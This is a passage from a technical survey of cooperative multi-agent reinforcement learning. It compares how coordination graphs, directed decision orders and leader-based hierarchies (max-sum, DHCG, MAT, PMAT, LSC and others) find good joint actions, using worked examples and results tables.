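Avoiding loops means leaving out some of the payoffs between agents. A fixed tree over 20 agents has only 19 of the 190 possible links, so it omits most interactions. To address this, Yang and colleagues' SOP-CG method chooses a new loop-free graph at each time step.

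### How accuracy falls as the team grows

To test max-sum outside the worst case, Yang and colleagues generated random complete graphs with 2 to 18 agents, each with three actions. Each pair's payoff was −1, 0 or 1 at random, plus normally distributed noise. For each team size, they ran max-sum for 100 rounds on 1,000 random instances and compared its answer with the best joint action, found by trying every combination (about 387 million for 18 agents). As teams grew, max-sum found the best joint action steadily less often, and the gap in value between its choice and the best one widened.

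More rounds would probably not have helped, since earlier methods usually stop before ten. The graph's density is the likelier cause, because a complete graph of 18 agents contains 816 triangles. The payoffs in this test are also unusually difficult. They are unrelated to one another, so many loops contain conflicts like the one between the robots. Payoffs learned from a real task may conflict less.

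The second test therefore used learned payoffs. Yang and colleagues built a one-step game in which 3k agents are randomly split into k groups of three. Every agent can take action A, but only a random subset can also take action B. Each agent that takes B incurs a penalty of 0.5, and the team receives 2.5 if all three members of a group take it, for a net gain of 1. An agent should therefore choose B only if the chance that both partners also choose it is above one in five. In each game, only one group has three members who can all take B, so the best possible return is 1.

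Yang and colleagues trained their own tree-based method and the complete-graph method of Böhmer and colleagues for 150,000 episodes, with k from 2 to 7. The tree-based method reached the best return at every size. The complete-graph method got low returns from k = 5 (15 agents) upward. They also checked its choices against its own learned values and found that it picked the highest-valued joint action less often as the team grew. It often failed to find that action, which was an obstacle in addition to any errors in those values.

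At k = 5, a complete graph has 105 links, and only 15 of them join members of the same group. The other 90 carry no payoff, but a neural network rarely outputs exactly zero, so they probably add noise that circulates with everything else. The trees left out most links of this kind. With seven groups, a tree can hold at most 14 links inside groups, two per group, and the trees chosen after training held all 14.

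The two methods differ in more than their search, so this game alone cannot show that max-sum was at fault. A smaller experiment on Aloha, a task in which ten agents each have two actions, gives stronger evidence. Yang and colleagues gave the method of Böhmer and colleagues a fixed graph that matched the task's real structure. With max-sum, its peak performance was about the same as the tree-based method's. When they kept the graph but replaced max-sum with an exhaustive search, the peak was higher than the tree-based method's.

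### Learning from the wrong maximum

A wrong maximum harms training because agents mostly act greedily once early exploration is over. A bad search makes the team choose bad joint actions, which fill its stored experience. The team then learns a lot about mediocre joint actions and little about the best one.

The second error enters through the training target. Q-learning adjusts the value of the current joint action toward

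y = r + γ · max over a′ of Q(s′, a′),

where s′ is the next state. The maximum is the same search again. Suppose the next state has the payoffs of the three robots, and max-sum stops after round 1 with left, right, right. The search returns 6 instead of 7, and with γ = 0.99 the target comes out 0.99 too low. Under a given value function no joint action can beat the best one, so errors of this kind always push the target down. The reduced value then enters the targets for earlier states.

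Amaya-Corredor, Calvo-Fullana and Jonsson (2026), in *Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, bound how much these losses accumulate. If the search for the best joint action loses at most ε in any one step, it adds at most ε / (1 − γ) to the error in the learned values, or 100ε when γ = 0.99. This term is zero if the graph is a tree. The bound also contains a term for interactions that the graph leaves out, and this term generally grows as links are removed. A designer therefore has to choose between a sparse graph that omits some payoffs and a dense one whose best joint action the team may fail to find.

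### Ending is not the same as being right

Liu and colleagues base their convergence guarantee for Deep Hierarchical Communication Graph (DHCG) on its one-way links. They start from the correct premise that parallel message passing on undirected graphs with loops is not guaranteed to converge.

Message passing on a DAG is guaranteed to end at a fixed point after as many rounds as the graph is deep, but DHCG does not ensure that its graphs are always acyclic. It penalizes loops during training and teaches its graph network to imitate a nearby DAG, which makes loops rare but does not rule them out.

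The fixed point is not necessarily the best joint action. The value-based version of DHCG sums payoffs over unordered pairs, as in a coordination graph. The arrows determine which agents hear from which others, but they do not change which joint action is best, and the difficulty of finding it depends on the skeleton.

In a diamond-shaped communication graph, for example, agent 1 sends to agents 2 and 3, and both send to agent 4. Agents 1, 2 and 3 each choose left or right, and the team loses 5 for each of agents 2 and 3 that differs from agent 1. Agent 4 chooses to push or wait. Pushing earns 5 if agent 2 chooses left and another 5 if agent 3 chooses right. Waiting earns 4 with each of them whatever they choose, for a total of 8.

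Suppose the agents run max-sum along the arrows. Agent 1 could match whichever side agent 2 takes, so its message to agent 2 is (0, 0), and so is its message to agent 3. Agents 2 and 3 then each report that pushing can earn 5 on their own side. Agent 4 compares 10 for pushing with 8 for waiting and pushes. But the two reports require agent 1 to be on the left and the right at once, so the team can earn at most 5 by pushing. The procedure ends after two rounds, as guaranteed, with a joint action worth at least 3 less than the best.

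Messages in DHCG can also carry actions the agents have already chosen, which removes this double counting because agent 4 would see where agents 2 and 3 really are. But agents early in the order then commit before they know how the rest will respond, which creates another problem. *Action Dependency Graphs for Globally Optimal Coordinated Reinforcement Learning* gives a three-agent example on the line 1–2–3, where the joint action 0, 0, 0 is worth 2 and 1, 1, 1 is worth 1.2. Agents 1 and 3 decide first, and agent 2 sees both choices. If agents 1 and 3 are used to choosing 1, neither gains by switching alone, and the team can stay at 1.2. This graph is a DAG, and even its skeleton has no loops. The diamond has the same arrangement, with agents 2 and 3 both feeding agent 4 and neither seeing the other.

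Liu and colleagues acknowledge part of this. A team deciding agent by agent, they note, may end at a joint policy that no single agent can improve but that is not the best overall. They say this is why the policy-based version of DHCG failed in the hunting game even at the milder penalty.

Two of their comparisons look different if we check the skeleton for cycles. They write that SOP-CG cannot guarantee convergence because its graphs are undirected, but those graphs are trees or separate pairs, for which Pearl's guarantee holds. They also blame cycles for the weak results of a fixed star, but a star's skeleton has none. The graph they call a line, which they count as acyclic, links every pair of agents, so its skeleton does have cycles. The star more likely did badly because its links join the wrong agents. DHCG's good results may likewise come more from the links it learns to keep than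 from the direction of its arrows.

### Learned coordination graphs in 2025 and 2026

Recent work has avoided the problem more than solved it. Amaya-Corredor and colleagues still link every pair of agents and run max-sum for ten rounds with the damping described above. They add a second set of learned payoffs for safety constraints and test teams of up to ten agents that must cover landmarks without colliding. They report near-optimal joint actions on these graphs, but acknowledge that nothing guarantees convergence and that denser graphs amplify the error. Their task is also a mild test of the effect of loops, because the collision penalties that tie pairs together are weak compared with the rewards for reaching landmarks. They say exhaustive search is feasible only for three or four agents, so it is hard to check whether the joint actions are near-optimal for ten.

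Much of the other work learns which links to keep. *Do LLM-derived graph priors improve multi-agent coordination?* (2026) describes several recent methods whose graphs change over time with the agents' situation. Fewer links mean fewer loops, but most of these methods do not select for loop-free graphs. According to *Heterogeneous Information-Bottleneck Coordination Graphs for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), they usually choose links by attention weights, thresholds or the variance of payoffs, without a theoretical criterion for whether a link should exist. A sparse learned graph can therefore still contain a triangle, and a single triangle can make max-sum unreliable.

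*Action-Graph Policies* (Gupta, Hare and colleagues, 2026) drops the search. Its graph has one node for every action available to every agent, and an attention network learns which actions fit together. Each agent receives a summary of the result, and then all agents act at once, with no rounds of payoff messages. On a set of standard coordination tasks, the method succeeded 80 to 95% of the time, against 10 to 25% for other methods. It also addresses a limit that better search would not remove, which is that payoffs for pairs cannot express every dependence among three or more agents. However, the method is not guaranteed to find the best joint action. The network has to learn during training what max-sum tries to compute at each decision, and because every action is linked to every other, the number of links grows with the square of the team's total number of actions.

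## Deciding in order along a directed acyclic graph

Agents that run max-sum exchange payoffs before any of them commits to an action. Agents can instead commit one at a time, each announcing its choice to those that decide later. An announced choice is final, so it cannot return through a loop as a revised estimate. The team must then determine which earlier choices each agent needs to see and who should decide first.

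### From the chain rule to a sparse graph

The chain rule lets us write any joint policy as a sequence of individual choices, in whatever order we list the agents. If every agent sees all earlier actions, the policy is auto-regressive and its action dependency graph is the densest DAG. In a sparser graph, each agent sees only some of the earlier actions. If P(i) stands for the agents with a link to agent i, its parents, the policy becomes

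π(a | s) = π₁(a₁ | s, a_P(1)) × … × πₙ(aₙ | s, a_P(n))

With no links at all, the agents choose independently.

Each link in the DAG enlarges the policy table. With ten agents and six actions each, an agent with p parents can face 6ᵖ combinations of their actions, and it needs five probabilities for each one (the sixth follows from the others). Independent agents need 50 numbers per state in total, and a line of agents needs 275. The densest DAG needs 60,466,175, the same as a table over all joint actions, because the chain rule rearranges the joint policy without making it smaller. If no agent has more than three parents, 10,800 numbers are enough.

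Neural networks do not store such tables, but they still have to learn good answers to the combinations that matter.

### Less drift for agents that decide later

Seeing earlier actions removes part of the non-stationarity that makes team learning hard. Suppose predator 2 sees predator 1's action in the hunting game with a penalty of 5. If predator 1 catches, the team earns 10 if predator 2 also catches and −5 if it does anything else. If predator 1 does not catch, those values are −5 and 0. These four values stay the same when predator 1's policy changes, so predator 2 can learn from all its past experience. If predator 2 could not see the action, the value of catching would be 15q − 5, where q is the probability that predator 1 catches, and q changes throughout training.

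Predator 1's problem still changes as predator 2 learns. Its value for catching is 15p − 5, where p is the probability that predator 2 responds by catching too. With a random partner, p is 0.2 and catching is worth −2, as before. Once predator 2 has learned to follow, catching is worth 10. In a longer order, the last agent has a fixed one-step problem, but the first agent still faces drift from every agent after it. Future rewards also depend on how all the teammates will act at later time steps, and seeing their current actions doesn't remove that drift.

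Deciding in order predates the work on sparse graphs. *AOAD-MAT* (Takayama and Fujita, 2025) credits an earlier Q-learning method, ACE, with using sequential decisions to reduce the team's problem to a single-agent one. Deciding in order helps only if predator 1 is still trying to catch by the time predator 2 has learned to follow, and the ordering does not ensure this (the policy-based version of DHCG failed in this game).

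### Where gradient learning ends up

Dingyang Chen and Qi Zhang analyze learning with DAG policies in *Context-Aware Bayesian Network Actor-Critic Methods for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. They assume that every agent sees the full state and stores a table with one adjustable number θ for each state, each combination of parent actions and each action of its own. A softmax turns the numbers into probabilities. All agents then follow the exact gradient of the team's value, which has the form

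∂V/∂θᵢ(s, a_P, aᵢ) = 1/(1 − γ) × d(s, a_P) × πᵢ(aᵢ | s, a_P) × Aᵢ(s, a_P, aᵢ)

Here d(s, a_P) measures how often the team reaches state s and the parents choose a_P. The advantage Aᵢ is the expected return after agent i chooses aᵢ, minus the expected return just before it chooses. Apart from the parents' actions, the formula is the same as for a single agent, because the proof treats those actions as part of the state.

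Chen and Zhang prove that if each agent's policy converges, the policies end in a Nash equilibrium, where no agent gains by deviating alone. Convergence is a strong assumption, and they do not prove it. They also assume that the team keeps visiting every state, that rewards are bounded and that the learning steps are small enough. For five agents, a discount factor of 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, the step size can be at most 0.000000025.

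A Nash equilibrium can be poor even when the graph is as dense as possible. Suppose two agents earn 1 if both choose 0, earn 0.6 if both choose 1, and earn nothing otherwise. Agent 1 decides first, and agent 2 sees its choice. If agent 1 always chooses 1 and agent 2 chooses 1 whatever it sees, neither gains by changing alone. Agent 1 would earn nothing by switching to 0, because agent 2 would still choose 1. Agent 2 gains nothing by changing its response to 0, because agent 1 never chooses 0.

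The gradient formula has the same problem. As agent 1 chooses 0 less often, d(s, 0) shrinks, and so does the gradient that would lead agent 2 to answer 0 with 0. Chen and Zhang therefore add the assumption that every combination of state and parent actions keeps a positive chance of occurring. This gives a stronger result for the densest possible DAG, where learning ends at the best joint policy.

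### When a sparse graph is enough

Jianglin Ding, Jingcheng Tang and Gangshan Jing show in *Action Dependency Graphs for Globally Optimal Coordinated Reinforcement Learning* that a team can often do without most of these links. Their theorem uses a stricter definition of a settled policy, under which each agent must respond optimally to every combination of parent actions, including those that never occur, given how the other agents behave. In the two-agent example, agent 2 would have to answer 0 with 0, so agent 1 would gain by switching.

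The theorem also requires a coordination graph. List the agents in the order in which they decide. A policy that is settled in the strict sense is the best possible joint policy if, for every agent i,

P(i) = all earlier agents linked, in the coordination graph, to i or to any agent after i.

The proof runs backward from the last agent. That agent sees the action of every earlier agent with which it shares a payoff, so it can choose the best action whatever the team has done so far. The second-to-last agent can rely on the last agent to do this. It also sees the action of every earlier agent that affects its own payoffs or the last agent's, so it can choose the best action for both of them. The same argument applies to each agent back to the first. Variable elimination, the exact search that the three robots in the triangle could use, is similar. Each robot there lists its best reply to the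 robots that remain, and here each agent learns such a list as its policy.

If the coordination graph has no links, no agent needs to see any other, and every Nash equilibrium is optimal. If every pair of agents has a link, the condition requires the densest DAG.

### Three agents on a line

The theorem explains when a team can leave the poor equilibrium in the paper's game on the line 1–2–3, where the team earns 2 if all agents choose 0 and 1.2 if all choose 1. These totals would result if each linked pair earned 1 when both agents choose 0, 0.6 when both choose 1, and nothing when they differ.

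If the agents choose independently, the team can get stuck at a reward of 1.2. The reward drops to 0.6 if only agent 1 or only agent 3 switches to action 0, and to zero if only agent 2 does.

Now let them decide in the order 1, 2, 3, with links 1 → 2 and 2 → 3. Agent 3's best answer is to copy agent 2. Agent 2 can then work out what the team earns for each of its answers:

| Agent 1 chose | Agent 2 answers 0 | Agent 2 answers 1 |
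|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 + 1 = 2 | 0 + 0.6 = 0.6 |
| 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 |

Agent 2 does best by copying agent 1. Agent 1 therefore earns the team 2 by choosing 0 and 1.2 by choosing 1, so it chooses 0 and the others follow. The graph meets the condition, which requires agent 2 to see agent 1 because the two are linked. Agent 3 needs to see only agent 2, because agent 1 has no link to agent 3 and no agent comes after agent 3.

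As the previous section noted, the team can stay at 1.2 with the links 1 → 2 and 3 → 2. If agent 1 switches to 0 while agent 3 stays at 1, agent 2 does best by choosing 0, which earns 1 from one pair and nothing from the other. The team drops to 1, even though every agent responds as well as it can to every combination of its parents' actions.

This graph fails the condition when the agents are ordered 1, 3, 2. Agent 3 comes before agent 2, and agent 1 has a coordination link to agent 2, so agent 3 must see agent 1. The graph has no link from agent 1 to agent 3. If we add that link, agent 3 can answer 0 with 0, and agent 1 gains by switching.

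The middle agent could also decide first. The links 2 → 1 and 2 → 3 meet the condition, and agents 1 and 3 can then decide at the same time, so the depth is 1 instead of 2.

Meeting the condition also fixes the diamond from the previous section, where agent 4 received incompatible reports about agent 1. Agent 3 must see agent 2, because agent 2 has a payoff link to agent 4, which decides later. Adding the edge 2 → 3 is enough, but it requires an extra round.

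### The order decides how many links the team needs

In a star-shaped coordination graph of ten agents, the number of links needed depends on when the hub decides. If the hub decides first, each of the other nine agents needs to see only the hub, which takes nine links. If the hub decides last, every outer agent shares a payoff with an agent that has not yet decided, so all later agents must see it. The team then needs all 45 possible links.

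Ding, Tang and Jing note that finding the order with the fewest links is analogous to finding the best elimination order for variable elimination, a problem known to be NP-complete. They instead use a greedy rule that fills the last position first and, at each step, picks the agent that would need to watch the fewest earlier agents.

The rule counts links but not depth. One of their test problems is a 3×3 grid of traffic signals, where neighboring signals share a payoff. The graph they use for it has 20 links, compared with 36 in the densest DAG, but each signal waits for the one before it, so both graphs have a depth of 8. If the middle row decides first, the top and bottom rows can follow in parallel, because no link joins them. That order also meets the condition, with 22 links and a depth of 5.

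The theorem requires conditions that few real tasks meet exactly. Every agent must see the full state, the designer must know the coordination graph, and the team's long-term value must split into payoffs along the graph's links. The paper's sufficient condition for this split is that both the reward and the next-state probabilities are sums of terms for linked pairs. Even three robots that each control only their own movement generally do not satisfy it, because the probability of their joint next position is a product of three terms. In practice, the graph is usually an approximation.

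For small problems with known rules, the paper also gives a learning procedure. Agents store tables and update one at a time, each choosing its best response to every combination of its parents' actions. If the condition holds and no agent ever faces a tie, the team reaches the best joint policy after finitely many updates. Agents can handle ties by keeping their current action unless another is strictly better. If the condition fails, the team's value still stops changing, but the individual policies may not converge.

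### Fixed graphs in small games

Chen and Zhang tested their theory in a game where each agent has a local state of 0 or 1. An agent's action sets its own next state, with a 10% chance of error, and the team earns more when more agents are in the same state. They computed exact gradients for 2, 3 and 5 agents and ran each case with 50 random seeds. As the theorem predicts, the amount any single agent could gain by changing alone fell close to zero.

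The densest DAG gave the best results throughout, but it did not reach the optimum and it learned most slowly. The authors attribute the gap to their extra assumption, because the chance of some parent actions shrank toward zero. A line of agents did about as well as the densest DAG with five agents, but with three agents it did poorly, close to independent choice. (With two agents a line is the densest DAG.)

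Ding, Tang and Jing designed games with several equilibria on a star, a ring, a tree and a mesh, with five actions per agent. In their ring of five agents, everyone choosing action 0 earns 5, and no agent gains by switching alone. The best joint action earns 14.1, mostly because agents 1 and 5 receive 10 if both choose action 1. Independent policies often got stuck in poor equilibria, while the sparse and the densest DAGs both reached the optimum. The sparse DAG also needed less computation per learning step. These results confirm the theorem in games built to meet its conditions, but they don't show how often real tasks have such poor equilibria.

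### Traffic signals and StarCraft battles

In the traffic simulation, each of nine signals observed only its own intersection. Ding, Tang and Jing added action dependencies to QMIX and to MAPPO, a method whose agents act independently but share a central critic during training. They ran each version with ten seeds. Policies using either the sparse or the densest DAG learned faster than independent policies but performed only marginally better. They suggest that signals that observe so little cannot make much use of one another's actions.

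The StarCraft results are less consistent. For MMM2, a hard map on which ten units fight twelve, Ding, Tang and Jing designed a coordination graph by hand and derived from it a DAG with 24 of the 45 possible links. Over ten seeds, QMIX with this sparse DAG beat plain QMIX, but QMIX with the densest DAG did worse than plain QMIX. Ding, Tang and Jing suggest that denser policies need more training data.

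They also compared their method with that of Böhmer and colleagues, which did worse with the hand-made graph than with all pairs linked. They suggest that max-sum loses accuracy when a graph has fewer links, but this contradicts the tests by Kok and Vlassis, in which max-sum did best on sparse graphs. The hand-made graph may instead have omitted payoffs that mattered.

Chen and Zhang got a different result on the same map with MAPPO, where the densest DAG clearly beat independent policies, though they used only five seeds per map. The two groups used different base algorithms, so their results do not directly contradict each other, but they show that a dense DAG can help or hurt depending on the method it is used with.

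Chen and Zhang's main method uses a network to produce the DAG from the agents' observations. In the small coordination game with two agents, it did better than the densest fixed DAG, perhaps because a changing graph makes agents try more combinations of parent actions. The two did about equally well with five agents and on Aloha, the ten-agent task in which neighbors should not send messages at the same time. Both beat independent policies on Aloha, but the agents there shared their observations as well as their actions, so the gain does not come from action dependencies alone.

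The density of the learned graphs roughly indicates how much a task rewards action dependencies. Without pressure toward sparsity, density rose from 50% to 53% of the possible links in the five-agent game and to 62% in Aloha. It reached about 70% on MMM2 and almost 100% on a second StarCraft map, 6h_vs_8z.

Chen and Zhang then trained agents on the two StarCraft maps with a dense DAG and gradually reduced its density to zero, so that the trained agents act independently and need no messages. On 6h_vs_8z, performance dropped sharply as the links disappeared and then recovered. On MMM2, the change was smoother. On both maps, the final independent policies beat policies that had been independent throughout training. This fits the observation that independent policies can represent good joint behavior, but that behavior is hard to learn with independent policies. Agents may therefore need messages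 only during training.

### Who should decide first

Much of the research on order concerns the densest DAG, which has the same number of links in every order. This research starts from the Multi-Agent Transformer (MAT), which Muning Wen and co-workers introduced in 2022. *PMAT* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes how MAT works. An encoder network reads all the agents' observations and estimates how good the situation is. A decoder network then produces the actions one at a time, each based on the observations and the actions already produced. During training the recorded actions are all available, so the decoder can process them in parallel, but when the team acts, the decoder has to produce them in sequence.

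MAT relies on the fact that, for any ordering of the agents, the advantage of a joint action equals the sum of the agents' individual advantages, each measured given the actions of the agents before it. So if every agent picks an action with a positive advantage, the joint action also has a positive advantage.

The identity doesn't guarantee that such steps lead to the best joint action. In the earlier example of two predators with a penalty of 5, if each catches with probability 0.2, the team's expected reward is −1.2. If predator 1 catches, the expected reward falls to −2, so catching has an advantage of −0.8. If predator 2 then catches as well, the team earns 10, an advantage of 12. The two advantages add up to 11.2, as the identity requires. But if predator 1 chooses an action with a positive advantage, it will move away instead, for an advantage of 0.2.

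MAT uses a fixed or random order. Hu and colleagues argue that the order should depend on the situation. In their example from a football simulation, one player has the ball and a teammate has a clear shot. If the teammate decides first, it chooses to shoot, and the player with the ball sees this and passes.

Their method, PMAT, learns a score for each agent from the encoder's output. It then draws the order one agent at a time, choosing each with a probability equal to its share of the remaining agents' total score. With scores of 4, 2 and 1, the order 1, 2, 3 has a probability of 4/7 × 2/3, or about 38%. Sorting by score during training would make learning hard, because small changes in the scores either leave the order unchanged or flip it abruptly. After training, the agents act in order from highest to lowest score. The scoring network learns from the joint advantage, so the method avoids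 comparing all n! orders, of which there are 3,628,800 for ten agents.

The table gives win rates for two StarCraft maps and average scores for two football tasks. In HAPPO, agents act independently but update their policies one after another.

| | PMAT | MAT | HAPPO | MAPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft, 10m_vs_11m | 99.4% | 97.5% | 93.1% | 75.0% |
| StarCraft, MMM2 | 85.0% | 75.0% | 61.9% | 58.8% |
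| Football, pass and shoot | 0.964 | 0.947 | 0.890 | 0.948 |
| Football, counterattack | 0.899 | 0.780 | 0.533 | 0.588 |

Learning the order helped most on MMM2 and in the counterattack. MMM2 mixes three types of unit, whereas all ten units on the other map are identical. MAT with a random order at each decision did worse than PMAT on every task shown, and its results on the counterattack varied widely. Changing the order at random can therefore make results less stable from run to run.

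Takayama and Fujita instead build the order step by step, with a decoder that outputs the current agent's action and predicts which agent should decide next. Only the first agent is fixed in advance. They report better results than MAT on StarCraft and on simulated robots with several controllers. The value of a learned order may depend on the method, because Chen and Zhang found no benefit from letting their network rearrange the agents on MMM2 or 6h_vs_8z, and fixed the order there.

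A better order may also leave the underlying learning problem unsolved. *Bridging MARL to SARL* (Zhao, Gao and Li, 2026) uses a game in which two agents each choose A or B, and agent 1 decides first. The team's reward is 1 if both choose A, 100 if both choose B, −100 if agent 1 chooses B and agent 2 then chooses A, and 0 if agent 1 chooses A and agent 2 then chooses B.

Suppose both agents are still choosing at random, and agent 1 tries B and agent 2 answers A. Agent 1's own advantage is only −0.25, while agent 2's is −100. MAT multiplies both agents' updates by the joint advantage, so agent 1 is penalized for agent 2's mistake and tries B less often. Agent 2 then gets fewer chances to learn to answer B. Over many samples, agent 2's good and bad answers would average out, so the harm comes mainly from updating on small samples. B becomes agent 1's better choice once agent 2 answers B slightly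 more than half the time, but the team may stop trying B before then.

### Coordinating without an order

Zhao and colleagues therefore drop the decision order. In their method, CMAT, a central network reads all observations and produces a vector that serves as a shared plan. All agents then choose their actions at once, each using the plan and its own part of the encoder's output. The team trains as if it were a single agent with many actions. Over five seeds on StarCraft, robot-control and football tasks, CMAT beat MAT, PMAT and other methods in most scenarios, and after an extra phase of training it beat them in all scenarios. The method needs a central controller that sees everything, and Zhao and colleagues do not claim a stronger convergence guarantee.

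Gupta and colleagues pursue the same goal for teams without a central controller. In their Action-Graph Policies, each action's node also includes its agent's observation, and two attention layers spread this information before all the agents act at once.

Their clearest test gives each of six agents a private random number between 0 and 1. The team wins only if exactly the two agents with the highest numbers act. If all the agents follow the same rule and see only their own number, their best rule is to act when it exceeds 2/3, which succeeds 32.9% of the time. Action-Graph Policies succeeded 95.7% of the time, and the other methods between 23.2% (QMIX) and 45.0% (the method of Böhmer and colleagues). In a variant that also penalizes two agents with similar numbers for both acting, Action-Graph Policies still succeeded about 96% of the time. It also reached the highest final return on all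 six simulated tasks with moving agents, over five runs each.

Much of the advantage in the number game could come from shared observations. Each node contains its agent's number, so attention can give every agent all six numbers, which each agent can then rank for itself. When Gupta and colleagues removed the links between agents, success collapsed, but removing the links also stops the numbers from spreading. A comparison with agents that share only observations would separate the two explanations. The method of Böhmer and colleagues may have exceeded 32.9%, the limit for agents without messages, because its agents exchange payoff messages that depend on their numbers.

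The theory has a similar gap. Gupta and colleagues correctly prove that their policies can represent more than policies in which each agent sees only its own observation, because their agents share information. They also claim that the policies can let exactly one agent act, with each agent equally likely to be chosen, but this fails for identical agents with nothing to observe unless they share a random number. The summaries are a fixed function of the observations, and each agent then draws its action independently. CMAT has the same limit because its plan is also a fixed function of the observations.

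A team that decides in order can make this choice easily. With three agents, the first acts with probability 1/3. If it does not, the second acts with probability 1/2, and if neither acts, the third does. This is useful mainly during training, when agents must try coordinated actions before they know which is best.

Agents wait less when they act simultaneously. For 64 agents, two layers of attention replace the 63 rounds of the densest DAG. But with six actions per agent, each layer compares 384 nodes with one another, which takes 147,456 attention weights per head, while the DAG has 2,016 links.

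## Grouping agents under leaders

Agents that act simultaneously don't wait for each other's decisions, but a large team still needs an efficient way to share what its members see. One option is to pass messages through group leaders, as Sheng and colleagues do in Learning Structured Communication (LSC), which they believe was the first method to learn a communication hierarchy. At every time step, the agents form groups, exchange messages in three rounds, and then act simultaneously.

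### Electing the leaders

LSC's method of electing leaders comes from computer networking. *CBRP Functional Specification* (Jiang, Li and Tay, 1998) describes a routing protocol for mobile networks in which each cluster of devices elects one as its head. In the classic version, the device with the lowest ID among its neighbors wins. Hakimifar, Hosseini-Seno and colleagues, in *An Efficient Cluster-based Routing Protocol for Mobile Ad Hoc Networks*, criticize this rule for ignoring the devices' mobility and energy. LSC replaces the fixed ID with a learned weight.

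Each agent feeds its own observation into a neural network, the weight generator, and picks a weight of 0, 1 or 2. A higher weight is a stronger bid to lead. The agent broadcasts its weight to everyone within a set radius (6 grid cells in LSC's battle game), and the election follows three rules:

- A leader from the previous time step keeps its role unless another leader within the radius has a higher weight.
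- A follower with a leader within the radius stays a follower.
- Any other agent is undecided. If it hears no higher weight during a fixed waiting time, it becomes a leader and announces this to its neighbors. If it does hear one, it waits twice as long for a leader's announcement, and becomes a leader itself only if none arrives.

Suppose four agents stand in a row, four cells apart, with weights 1, 2, 1 and 0. Each can reach only the agents next to it. Agent 2 hears no weight higher than its own and becomes a leader, and agents 1 and 3 follow it. Agent 4 hears a weight of 1 from agent 3 and waits for a leader's announcement. But agent 3 is a follower, and agent 2 is out of range at eight cells away, so agent 4 hears no announcement and becomes a leader despite having the lowest weight.

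Agent 3 is now within the radius of both leaders. Sheng and colleagues describe groups with one leader each, but their pseudocode links every leader to all followers within its radius, so agent 3 joins both groups.

The rules also favor existing leaders. If agent 3 spots an enemy at the next step and raises its weight to 2 while agent 2's drops to 0, the leaders stay the same, because agent 3 still has a leader nearby and agent 2 has no other leader within range.

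With only three weights, ties are common, and the paper handles them inconsistently. In the text, a leader keeps its role only if every other leader nearby has a lower weight, so two equal neighbors would both step down. In the pseudocode, a leader steps down only if a nearby leader has a higher weight, so both would stay. The battle scene has only three leaders, although every agent had chosen a weight of 1 or 2 and many agents with a 2 stood close together. Sheng and colleagues' program must therefore break ties in some way that the paper does not describe.

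### Up, across and down

LSC uses the same three rounds of communication as any grouped hierarchy. First, each leader sums its followers' encoded observations and combines the total with its own observation to form a group summary. Next, it builds a global summary from what the other leaders send. Finally, it sends its followers a message based on its own observation and both summaries. Every agent then scores its possible actions from what it has received, using a scoring network that all agents share.

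The radius limits only the links between leaders and followers. Leaders can message all other leaders at any distance, so three rounds are enough to cross the whole map. On the battle game's 40×40 grid, messages that travel less than six cells per round would need at least seven rounds to get from one edge to the other. In a real team, every agent would have to carry a long-range radio, since any agent may be elected leader.

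### Learning who should lead

The networks that encode messages and score actions can learn together because every calculation between them is smooth, so the error in an action's value produces a gradient for adjusting each network. Electing leaders interrupts this gradient, as sorting agents by score would in PMAT. If the weight generator scores weight 2 at 0.51 and weight 1 at 0.50, a tiny change in these scores leaves the leaders, messages and error unchanged, but a slightly larger one can abruptly change the leaders. The gradient of the error with respect to the scores is therefore zero almost everywhere and undefined at the jumps, so it can't be used to improve the weight generator.

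Sheng and colleagues avoid having to differentiate the election by adding a second learning task, in which choosing the weight is the action. Each agent keeps the observation and reward of the original task and uses Q-learning, with a discount factor of 0.98, to estimate a value Q(oᵢ, wᵢ) for each weight. During training, agents sometimes choose weights at random and learn by trial and error which ones tend to lead to higher rewards. Other methods make the communication graph itself an action.

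The second task has a weak learning signal. A follower with a leader nearby remains a follower whatever weight it picks, so much of its experience contains little information about which weight is better. When the weight matters, its effect on the reward depends on the other agents' weights, the messages and the actions that follow. The two tasks also make each other non-stationary, because the best weights depend on how the team uses messages, and the best use of messages depends on which agents lead.

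### A battle and a landmark game

In the battle game, 64 agents fight 64 enemies on a 40×40 grid. The enemies move twice as fast, hit twice as hard and have 10 health points against the agents' 4. They follow a policy trained in advance without communication. Each agent earns 5 for a successful attack and loses 2 for dying and 0.01 for attacking an empty cell, so rewards are individual, not shared.

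The second game has 12 agents and four landmarks. All agents receive a reward of 2 when exactly three of them reach a landmark, but lose 10 when more than three do. They also receive a small penalty that grows with their distance from the landmarks. Each agent observes where its teammates are, but observes a landmark only when it is close.

Sheng and colleagues trained each method for 1,750 episodes in the battle game and 3,000 in the landmark game, and then tested it 50 times.

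| | LSC | Star | Neighbor | No messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battle: enemies killed | 62.9 | 61.4 | 62.4 | 59.3 |
| Battle: own agents lost | 39.4 | 48.5 | 43.6 | 55.8 |
| Battle: kill-to-death ratio | 1.60 | 1.21 | 1.43 | 1.06 |
| Battle: mean reward | 1.13 | 1.04 | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| Landmarks: three agents arrived | 156 | 80 | 61 | 16 |
| Landmarks: too many arrived | 13 | 16 | 9 | 2 |
| Landmarks: mean reward | −54.6 | −68.2 | −69.1 | −78.1 |

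In the battle game, all four methods killed nearly every enemy and differed mostly in how many of their own agents survived. LSC lost about 16 fewer agents than the team without messages. (The star's ratio should be 1.26 given its kills and deaths, but this does not change the ranking.) In the landmark game, LSC overloaded a landmark once for every 12 successes, and the star did so once for every five. The team without messages rarely overloaded a landmark because it rarely reached one with three agents.

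In sample games, Sheng and colleagues saw LSC's agents, including some that had started far from the fighting, surround the enemy. Without messages, agents that saw no enemy retreated to the walls. With the star or neighbor graph, distant agents spread out to explore and the team failed to finish off the enemy.

These tests compared LSC only with variants of itself. Sheng and colleagues replaced its grouping with a star or a neighbor graph, or removed messages, and kept the same basic training settings. They did not test CommNet, which uses a star, or DGN, an earlier method with a neighbor graph, because these differ from LSC in too many other ways. This design isolates the effect of the graph well, but it does not show whether LSC beats the published methods. The shared settings may also suit LSC best.

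LSC's leaders can communicate across the whole map, which also complicates the comparison with the neighbor graph. Some of LSC's advantage there may come from longer range instead of grouping. But LSC also outperformed the star, which has global reach too. This result fits Sheng and colleagues' explanation that a team needs both local detail and global information.

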